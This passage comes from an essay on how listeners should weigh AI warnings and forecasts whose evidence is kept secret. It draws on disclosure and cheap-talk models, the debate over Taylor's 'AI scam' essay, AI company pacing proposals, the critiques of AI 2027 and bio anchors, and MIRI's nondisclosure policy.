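In 1983 Robert Verrecchia changed the model by making disclosure costly. In Smith's account of it, speakers reveal what they know only if this would improve the audience's opinion of them by more than the cost. Suppose that revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. The student who is just willing to reveal has a grade *T* for which

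*T* − 0.3 = (2.0 + *T*) / 2,

where the right-hand side is the average grade of everyone below *T*. This gives *T* = 2.6. Students above 2.6 reveal their grades, and the silent ones average 2.3, so the unravelling stops partway. If the cost were a full grade point or more, nobody would reveal anything.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that wouldn't affect their firms' future earnings. In Smith's version of one explanation, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Suppose half the students haven't received their grades yet. Smith's equations imply that everyone with a grade below about 2.83 will stay silent, because employers can't distinguish them from students who have no grades yet. Employers will treat any silent student as if they had a 2.83.

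An AI company's silence about a danger is ambiguous because outsiders don't know whether the company has investigated it. Similarly, a researcher who claims to have secret reasons may have a detailed argument or, like Sutskever on the economics of AI, a strong intuition and nothing to publish.

In these two models, silence reflects less badly on a speaker, but that doesn't help one whose evidence is exceptionally good. The class average is 3.0, and silent students fall below it in both models. Everyone with a high grade reveals their grade. So if publishing did the same harm whatever the argument, listeners would still be right to think secret arguments were weaker than average.

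Adding more informed speakers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure has a downside for the speaker, each speaker may reveal less because others might reveal something, and the listener can end up worse off than with fewer speakers. Their main theorem also helps explain why arguments over secret evidence are so hard to settle. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, closer to the belief they themselves started with. A forecaster with short timelines and a sceptic can therefore both sincerely believe that full disclosure would help their side.

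### When the best evidence is the most dangerous

Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that the cost of disclosure ought to depend on what the speaker has to disclose. For AI timelines it clearly does, because a better theory of how to build AGI would be more help to somebody trying to build it.

Suppose a speaker has weak, medium or strong evidence of a threat. The value of the evidence is the probability that a listener would assign to the threat after seeing it. The speaker wants listeners to believe in the threat but dislikes the harm that publishing the evidence would do, so the payoff from publishing is the value minus that harm. A speaker who warns without giving reasons avoids the harm, and the payoff is the probability that listeners assign to the threat after hearing an unexplained warning.

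| Evidence | Value | Chance | Cost of publishing | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

If speakers with medium evidence publish and the others don't, a listener who hears an unexplained warning should believe it with probability

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.21.

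No speaker then gains by switching between hiding and publishing their evidence. Hiding it gets any speaker 0.21. Speakers with weak or strong evidence hide it, because publishing would get them only 0.1 or 0.2, respectively. A speaker with medium evidence publishes it and gets 0.4.

So the listener gives the warning a probability of 0.21 whether the speaker has almost no evidence or evidence that would have convinced almost anyone. That is not far above the 0.1 that weak evidence deserves, but the listener is right to hold it, because six out of seven unexplained warnings in this example come from people with weak evidence and one comes from somebody with strong evidence.

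Accountants have studied similar cases. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm also encourages an opponent to do something that harms it, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only moderate values. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, added a fixed cost of disclosure to that model and found that this ruled out full disclosure. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, examined firms whose disclosure costs rise with their information advantage.

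Smith also distinguishes good news that would discourage competitors from good news that would attract them. A firm that has cut its costs is happy to announce it, because competitors may then produce less, whereas a firm that discovers strong demand for a product they could all sell has a reason to keep quiet. Evidence that a certain route leads to AGI is mostly the kind that would attract competitors. But in a model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton that Smith summarises, the incentive to hide such news disappears if a competitor is likely to enter the market anyway. Several companies are already spending heavily on building AGI, which weakens this excuse for silence.

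The three-type example has a second, uncomfortable solution. Suppose listeners adopt Grossman's scepticism and treat every unexplained warning as weak, worth only 0.1. The speaker with strong evidence now does better by publishing, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. Speakers with medium evidence still publish, so only weak evidence stays hidden and the listeners' scepticism is justified. Listeners are better informed than before, but only because the most dangerous evidence has been published. If the harm from publishing strong evidence were above 0.8 instead of 0.7, the speaker would withhold it even if listeners were completely sceptical.

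Anyone who urges the public to ignore all unexplained warnings should consider that this can lead speakers to publish reasoning they think is harmful, just to be believed. The effect depends on how much speakers care about being believed, since a speaker who cared only about safety would keep the reasoning private and accept the disbelief.

### Talk that costs nothing

A speaker with strong evidence would like to say that it is strong, but a speaker with weak evidence can say the same thing just as easily. According to Sobel's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2007), messages that take no effort and carry no penalty can be informative only if speakers who know different things want different responses from the listener. In the three-type example, all the speakers want to be believed as much as possible, so their descriptions of their own evidence are useless.

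But speakers don't always want the maximum response. A researcher who sees a small danger may want a modest precaution but not a panic. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in such cases talk can carry some information even when lying carries no penalty, though only in broad categories.

In the standard example, the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the speaker knows where. The listener wants to take a level of precaution equal to the danger. The speaker wants that level to be higher by a small amount *b*. If listeners believed exact figures, every speaker would add *b* to the true one and listeners would learn to subtract it, so exact figures can't remain credible.

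If *b* is 0.1, the speaker can credibly send just two messages, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for those above it. The listener responds to each with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a precaution of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so either message suits them equally. Speakers who see less danger prefer "low" and those who see more prefer "high", so nobody has a reason to lie. But a speaker who knows the danger is 0.95 sends the same message as one who knows it is 0.35.

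The listener learns nothing when the bias, *b*, is 0.25 or more. Three messages are possible when *b* is 0.05, and seven when it is 0.01. The bias need not be selfish. A researcher who cares more than the listener does about future generations will want more precaution at every level of danger, so the listener will have to discount that researcher's warnings just as they would a publicity seeker's.

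Sobel points out that even when informative talk is possible, there is always another outcome in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it, and neither can do better by changing their behavior alone. A small penalty for lying, or a few people who tell the truth regardless, can rule out this outcome. A speaker who expects to need the public's trust again faces such a penalty.

The models are also a reason not to treat a person's false-alarm rate as fixed. If listeners start responding generously to every unexplained warning, people who want a response have more reason to issue one. If this raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.5, a warning that once justified a belief of 25% would justify only 12%.

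### Deciding what to do

A listener doesn't have to settle whether a warning is true before acting on it. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the threat × loss avoided > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a security researcher tells the head of an AI company that attackers have a way to steal its models, but won't give reasons. A theft would cost the company $100 million, and any of three precautions would prevent it. Changing the passwords costs $50,000, an emergency audit $15 million and a long shutdown $40 million.

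At the original probability of 10%, the company should be willing to spend up to $10 million, so it should already have changed the passwords. An unexplained warning that raises the probability to 25% makes the audit worthwhile too, but the shutdown would require a probability above 40%. By Bayes' rule, the warning justifies a shutdown only if the researcher's false-alarm rate, the chance of raising such an alarm when there is no threat, is below 0.1. The company can therefore ask whether the rate is that low instead of whether it trusts the researcher in general.

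People who receive warnings about AI have a similar range of choices. They can spend an evening reading more about the subject, or bring forward a change they already planned, such as the faster switch to new encryption that US officials urged in December 2026. They can also give up a career or support a law that would stop an industry. A warning without reasons can be enough to justify the smaller steps but fall far short of justifying the drastic ones.

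Some speakers would answer that human extinction is so great a loss that even a small probability of it justifies almost any precaution. This argument depends little on the secret evidence. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 can at most triple the value of a precaution. If the stakes are high enough to justify a drastic measure when the probability is 25%, they would nearly always have justified it at 10%, before the warning. The speaker's case then rests on the size of the loss and on whether the measure would prevent it, and the speaker can usually argue both in public.

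## Is the appeal to danger a cover for motivated reasoning?

A listener who can't see the reasons for a warning has to guess how often the speaker gives false alarms, and many people start by asking what the speaker stands to gain. When Taylor's colleague heard that an AI organisation had secret reasons to expect AGI within 20 years, the colleague immediately replied, in Taylor's paraphrase, "Wow, that's a really good lie!" The colleague's point was that nobody could disprove it. Taylor found this response refreshing, and argued in her 2019 essay that social pressures push the AI field towards predicting AGI too soon.

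The appeal to danger can be a cover for motivated reasoning even if hardly anyone making it is lying. People engaged in motivated reasoning favor conclusions that serve them, often unconsciously. They could sincerely believe both that AGI is near and that the evidence is too dangerous to publish.

### Taylor's case

Taylor first argued that anyone who asks for a large grant has to justify the expense, and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI could arrive soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By Taylor's account, it received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. This pressure is surely real, but we can't tell from one project, chosen because it failed, how large the resulting error is.

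Fear of a rival can also attract money. Around 1960, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that didn't exist. Taylor called it a lie that the US Air Force told to build more weapons. One reader checked her reference and found that it described failed intelligence and political manipulation, which is closer to motivated reasoning than to lying. Taylor's example from AI was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the government launched in 1982 to create artificial intelligence using massively parallel computers and logic programming. It cost about $400 million and largely failed. Taylor treated it as a precedent for an imaginary "AI gap" that people used to justify more AI development.

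Taylor had heard people use similar reasoning about AI risk. They said that others, such as DeepMind or China, would soon build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first and discuss strategy in private to keep the others from getting the wrong ideas. Taylor thought that such claims rested on scary stories, and that exaggerating threats makes it harder for a community to notice real ones. But some rivals do exist. Szilard's fear of a German bomb resembled the fear of a missile gap, but Germany did have a uranium project.

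Taylor's third argument was that the field punishes its critics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, had long pointed out weaknesses in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2018 he tweeted an article in which a pioneer of deep learning seemed to agree with him. Taylor noticed that the researchers who replied seldom called him wrong. Some said everybody knew this already, or that he should offer an alternative. Another wanted him to take his criticism to the field rather than the press. Taylor argued that if critics must bring their own plan for building AGI, every acceptable criticism becomes another story about how AGI might come soon.

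The discussion that followed weakened this part of Taylor's case most. Zachary Lipton, whom she had quoted, replied that she had left out context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note linking to his reply. Yann LeCun, whom she also quoted, was telling the public that "we're very far from building truly intelligent machines." Some readers thought that Marcus had mainly annoyed people by claiming credit for ideas they already held. Researchers may well have treated Marcus unfairly, but it is hard to see how they were protecting short timelines.

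Taylor described her evidence as highly suggestive but not proof. She accepted that most of the distortion is not conscious lying and that some researchers might have real private evidence. She left the technical arguments mostly to Marcus, and said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the case for short timelines convincing. She was less cautious in her conclusion, writing that people were "being duped into believing a lie" and citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

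### The replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was applying it to people who honestly reported unconsciously biased reasoning. He asked her to imagine that he called her a liar who was trying to scam everyone, then explained that he only meant she had some bias, like all of us. Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious the investment fraudster Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way.

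Taylor is right that it makes no difference to someone estimating a false-alarm rate whether the speaker knows the alarm is false. It does matter to a listener who wants to ask a follow-up question, because a biased but honest forecaster will truthfully say whether they ran an experiment themselves or heard about it from a friend, and a fraud won't. Readers who take "scam" literally will therefore stop asking questions that could have helped them.

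Alexander also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or about why people support either American political party. If so, Taylor's essay gave nobody a reason to change their mind. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue the other side. But a court does hear the other side before it decides. Alexander proposed a better test, a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If far more of them were afraid to say "soon" than "not for a long time", the pressure would be against short timelines.

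He had some reason to expect that result, because people with short timelines also felt silenced. Taylor granted that this pressure would distort opinion towards mainstream views, including fairly long timelines, and said that one could model it alongside the others. Another commenter listed eminent researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far off, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The commenter said that many researchers feared the field would lose credibility and funding because of hype, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", when earlier booms collapsed. Someone else pointed out that the most comfortable position was to call AGI remote and narrower AI profoundly important, because it brought prestige without requiring anyone to think about the dangers.

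Alexander had also noted that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, where the profit motive hardly applies. The writer Sarah Constantin replied that nonprofits and academics have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. She argued that they sell knowledge, and that a technology with great opportunities and risks is "a great advertisement for universities and think tanks." She added that the opportunities and risks might still be real.

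By the end of the discussion, people had suggested plausible pressures in both directions, but nobody had measured them. One researcher, drafting a summary of the essay for other readers, agreed that the incentive to predict AGI soon was strong. The same researcher then did what Taylor was complaining about, putting a significant probability on short timelines and declining to explain why. The researcher said the reasons were too complicated to convey in a few words, and did not cite danger.

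### Being biased and being wrong

In 2019 Constantin expected a crash in public opinion that would cause legitimate research to lose its funding. About six years later she returned to the discussion and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects, and that AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives, were straightforwardly directionally correct". She still thought that they had made bad arguments and that "AGI" might have been the wrong name for what they saw coming.

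Her comment separates the question of whether the people who predicted AGI had something to gain from the question of whether they were right, which the dispute had treated as one. The boosters could have been as self-interested as Taylor supposed and still have predicted the next six years better than their critics. The forecast by the executives in her survey runs until 2029, and it looks much less foolish now than it once did.

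Evidence of bias should make a listener trust a warning less, because it raises the listener's estimate of the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, a warning from a researcher with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 raised belief from 10% to 25%. Suppose the listener learns that the researcher's salary depends on public alarm, and doubles the estimate to 0.4. The warning then raises belief to only 14%. If the estimate reaches 0.6, the same as the chance of a warning when the threat is real, the warning leaves belief at 10%.

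The probability of the threat goes no lower than 10% unless the researcher is more likely to warn when there is no threat. Exposing a speaker's motives can cancel their testimony, but it gives no reason to think that the threat is unreal. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% requires an argument about the technology. Taylor's essay could therefore justify ignoring the organisation with the secret reasons, but it couldn't show that AGI was more than 20 years away.

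By the same arithmetic, a warning is stronger evidence when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. A researcher who would lose their job by speaking up might warn of only 30% of real threats, but might also raise a false alarm in only 2% of cases where there is no threat. Such a warning would raise belief in the threat from 10% to over 60%.

The starting estimate also matters, and views about what estimate is sensible have changed. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) writes that many people long dismissed human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and asked for solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends. Schubert has some sympathy with that caution but doubts that it still favours long timelines, as it might have five or ten years earlier. In 2019, a sceptic could discredit the forecasters and default to "not soon", but that default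 now needs its own defence.

### The accusation moves to the companies

In 2026 this suspicion fell on the heads of the largest AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei followed the essay with an outline for legislation on 30 November.

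VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, were inclined to believe the companies. They reasoned that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, while these were begging for them, against their own interests. They also mentioned a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model, so motives are one of the few things they can argue about.

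David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thought the testimony served the companies very well. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes its regulation to its own advantage. He argued that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If audits and risk assessments cost $10 million a year, a company earning $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up earning $20 million would spend half. Sacks added that such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

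This argument is more useful than a charge of hypocrisy because anyone can check it without knowing what Amodei privately believes. How much it proves depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models and the companies that build them, so a narrow definition of "frontier" would spare most start-ups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei also opposes any broad ban on stricter state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would normally ask for such a ban and for weaker liability.

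Others had nearly the opposite suspicion, that Amodei was doing too little about a danger he believed in. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argued that all of the September proposals benefited Anthropic, partly because they would require the whole industry to adopt testing that the company already did. He also observed that how readers judge the essay will depend on whether they already think Amodei is responsible or a huckster. If so, the essay alone should not change their minds about him.

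In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Taylor would recognise this pattern, in which fear of a rival justifies building. But the argument has a respectable version. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does, in which case stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

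If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first by continuing, the chance of a good outcome is 70%, against 60% if it stops. But if its presence speeds up the race and takes ten points off both estimates, the advantage disappears. The conclusion depends on Anthropic being right about how much safer it is than its competitors and how little it accelerates them, and these are the judgements that motivated reasoning is most likely to distort. A second commenter expected Amodei to think the risk of disaster very low, perhaps under 1%, if his own company reached superintelligence first, and the founders of rival companies may well think the same of theirs.

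### Acts that cost something

A sincere company and a cynical one would both keep building and publish worried essays. To tell them apart, an observer has to find something only the sincere company would do.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the company's record mixed. In his view, it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

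The most prominent recent example is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

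Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland considered a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The group estimated that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

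These figures measure how much the delay helps the world, not how much Anthropic gives up. A company can make a large sacrifice that achieves very little and still be sincere. But a small delay also suggests a small sacrifice, because if research carried on and Anthropic's progress slipped by only a few days, its competitors probably gained only a few days too. One commenter beneath StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see what the company's computers are doing.

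Even a costly display of caution proves a company's sincerity only if it costs more than a cynical company would gain from it. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $300 million to a company, in customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators. If a delay earns that reputation and costs $100 million, a company with no interest in safety would choose it for the profit. If the delay costs $500 million, the cynical company would refuse because it would lose $200 million. A sincere company would accept that loss if it valued the added safety at more than $200 million. A good reputation is worth a great deal to a company that is about to sell shares, so an observer should have expected cheap displays of caution from Anthropic in late 2026 whatever its leaders believed.

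Karpf thought a worried man would postpone the share sale. Doing that, or supporting a rule that hurts Anthropic more than its competitors, would have been much more convincing. Amodei's stance on liability partly does the latter, since the company with the most customers has the most to lose in court, but he loses little by it until a legislature acts on it.

Karpf also predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals if they ever got in its way, and later events will show whether he was right. Amodei said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next model. If it has not met that standard when the delay is due to end in January, waiting longer would suggest that he meant it, while starting on schedule would suggest that the company wanted the publicity.

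## What is lost when nobody can examine the reasons?

Observers argue about Amodei's motives partly because they can't inspect the models that worry him. When a forecaster publishes their reasoning, critics can look for mistakes in it instead of questioning the forecaster's motives. In April 2025 one group published an AI forecast with its code, and by June someone outside the group had found faults that changed the predicted date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, began keeping its research private in 2018. Outsiders learned only years later that much of it had achieved little, and they still can't tell why.

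### A forecast that strangers could run

The open forecast was *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote *Timelines Forecast* to show that the date was plausible. It models when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

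The simpler version of the model extends a trend METR had measured. METR times people on coding tasks, then finds how long a task an AI can handle, which it calls the AI's time horizon. In early 2025, the best public AI model could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought it had to reach ten years and Jurkovic six weeks, but this version gave both a median date in 2027. Lifland's own median, which allowed for things the model left out, was 2030.

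In June a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique nearly as long as the write-up it criticised. One fault titotal found was in the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The model assumed that AI tools already made research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without them and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, then filled in the values between. When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

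The cause turned out to be a slip in the code. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add back the 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, that gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gives

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Simulated research therefore ran much too fast in the middle years. Fixing this alone moved the median date nine months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December.

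A deeper dispute concerned the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and however many there are, their total never exceeds

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever it is today. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. The median date only moved to 2035.

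The forecasters accepted that they had argued poorly for this curve, but they kept it and now thought it deserved more than 45% weight. They expected doublings to become easier as AI becomes more capable, so they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Meanwhile, titotal showed how much the choice of curve matters by fitting two curves to METR's measurements. Both fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

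Nobody has settled that disagreement, but anyone can see exactly where the two sides differ and what follows from each view. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* treats the curve as untrustworthy and sets its probability to about zero in the published code. Lifland has said that without the curve, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 becomes much less likely, though the chance stays above 10% if one accepts the rest of his updated model.

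The forecasters also withdrew one of their reasons for thinking that progress was accelerating, which was that companies used to hold finished models for months before release and now released them much sooner. Shrinking delays make models reach the public faster than the companies are really improving them, so the change was a reason to think progress was slower than it looked. The web page now marks the argument as mistaken.

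The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic. Addressing all the problems they raised, plus a few small ones the group found itself, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group still rejected most of titotal's criticisms and his verdict that the model was "bad", arguing that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone who had planned around the original forecast could accept that defence and still see how far to revise the plan. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* concluded that posting a long, wrong answer online is the way to get criticism this good.

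Because the scenario made dated predictions, its authors could also score it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%, and listed some clear misses, such as a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects. The update also gave most weight to a new measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve, the point titotal had attacked.

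A published model may not be the real reason for a forecast. One reader of the critique suspected that the forecasters had adjusted the parameters until the graphs matched their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to, but probably had to some extent, and that the modelling had also changed his timelines. Another reader thought the model was only a check that a view formed on other grounds didn't contradict known trends. If so, titotal could correct every line of code without addressing most of the forecasters' actual reasons. But readers could still see that the model relied on METR's data, and so avoid counting that trend twice.

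### One wrong number

The open forecast that has been tested longest so far is "biological anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when that much would become available. She arrived at a date in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

In his post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra estimated this rate at about 30% a year, but it was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the forecast assumed that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold each year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and less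 than 12 at the actual rate.

Cotra admitted in her report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, had spent less time on it than on any other main component, and had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, so readers knew which part to check. At least one critic pointed out this weakness at the time. In 2025 another critic, John Crox, put measured figures into a successor model by Tom Davidson, which moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

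*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* faults the whole method behind Cotra's estimates. One of her anchors was the total computation performed by all animals' nervous systems during evolution, more than 90% of which came from nematode worms. The essay takes this as a sign that the process producing the estimates was detached from reality, so the other estimates didn't deserve trust either. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date. Readers can check that claim, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bad method can also produce a moderate number.

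Even here, a commenter suspected that social pressure had fixed the conclusion in advance, and that if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been right, some other parameter would have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study had existed, which left Cotra little freedom. The commenter pointed out that when she later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. This is a better dispute than the ones about Taylor's unnamed organisation, because both sides could cite the report.

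### Nondisclosed by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies how to keep very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research". Most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because the institute expected their release to bring a particular safety benefit. The institute said it adopted the policy because open publication could help others build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

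Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the institute as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step useful, if only because it would provide data on the consequences.

Some of that data is now available. In its review of 2019, the institute described progress as slower than expected. At the end of 2020, it reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which its leaders had been most excited about, and said they were looking for more promising ones. In 2025 an employee, giving a personal view, said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though the employee still thought it had been the right bet.

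Ambitious research often fails, and the institute deserves credit for admitting that its own had failed when its donors might have preferred better news. But outsiders learned only that the work had failed, not why. When Cotra's forecast went wrong, Crox could replace the faulty figures and keep the rest. Nobody outside the institute could do that with its secret research or tell whether a different team should try the same idea again, so another group could spend years on it and fail for the same reason.

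There may have been successes too. Soares said the institute had used its undisclosed approach to solve an early version of the tiling agents problem, which is roughly how an AI could trust the successors it builds. A year later, the institute had not published the solution. One supporter, who was sure that Soares was telling the truth, wondered whether the result had proved less useful than hoped, which is a reasonable guess but one a supporter shouldn't have to make.

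### How donors coped

The institute was hard to evaluate even before it closed its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asked it for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (including Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written results in detail. A staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

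The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It had considered giving the institute $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. The institute had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. So publication alone did not let outsiders judge the work, even experts in a funded review.

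One of the five results, logical induction, received no outside review. It is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the institute considered it more impressive than its older work. The institute had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only one staff member and one adviser assessed it, after a presentation. According to a later defender, the institute spent almost six months deciding whether to release the result.

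It did release the paper, and Open Philanthropy later made a substantial donation because it liked the paper, according to the recollections of two participants in a 2019 discussion. The outside reviewers couldn't see the result in 2016, partly because it was secret and partly because it hadn't been written down, yet it eventually improved the funder's opinion. Under the 2018 policy, a comparable discovery might never have reached a reviewer.

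Larks, a pseudonymous donor, published reviews of AI safety charities in 2018 and 2019 and found it hard to support the institute in good faith while it disclosed so little. Larks argued that donors can't give money to people just because they say they are doing good things, since anyone could abuse that. Larks also saw simpler explanations for the silence than dangerous discoveries: the researchers might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets, or be doing something bad. Larks added that hiding the best work makes the whole field look unproductive to people who might otherwise join it.

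A defender answered that the institute had been cautious about publication long before 2018, so the policy was unlikely to be an excuse for having no results. The defender had never relied on other experts to check the research anyway. Most academics and companies had ignored it when it was open, and the few outsiders who engaged with it mainly said they didn't see why it would work. The defender instead trusted the judgement of the institute's leaders, based on years of reading their public writing about AI risk.

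That is a coherent way to donate, but it means judging the researchers instead of their research. The leaders could be right that AI is dangerous and still choose a research direction that fails, as they seem to have done. The defender saw some of this risk, and wrote that without occasional results and frank annual reports, there was a large chance of an unpleasant surprise after about five years, when the institute might announce that it had gradually realised the research was doomed. The institute actually announced limited progress about one year later.

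Donors also couldn't tell what the institute was withholding because it was dangerous. In a 2025 forum discussion, an employee said people were giving a little too much weight to the fear of speeding up AI. According to the employee, that fear was why the institute closed its research, but not why it didn't publish a full budget and complete lists of its outputs. It published some of these in some years. When it didn't, it was because it wanted the flexibility to try many unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively, and it was content to appeal only to donors who accepted that.

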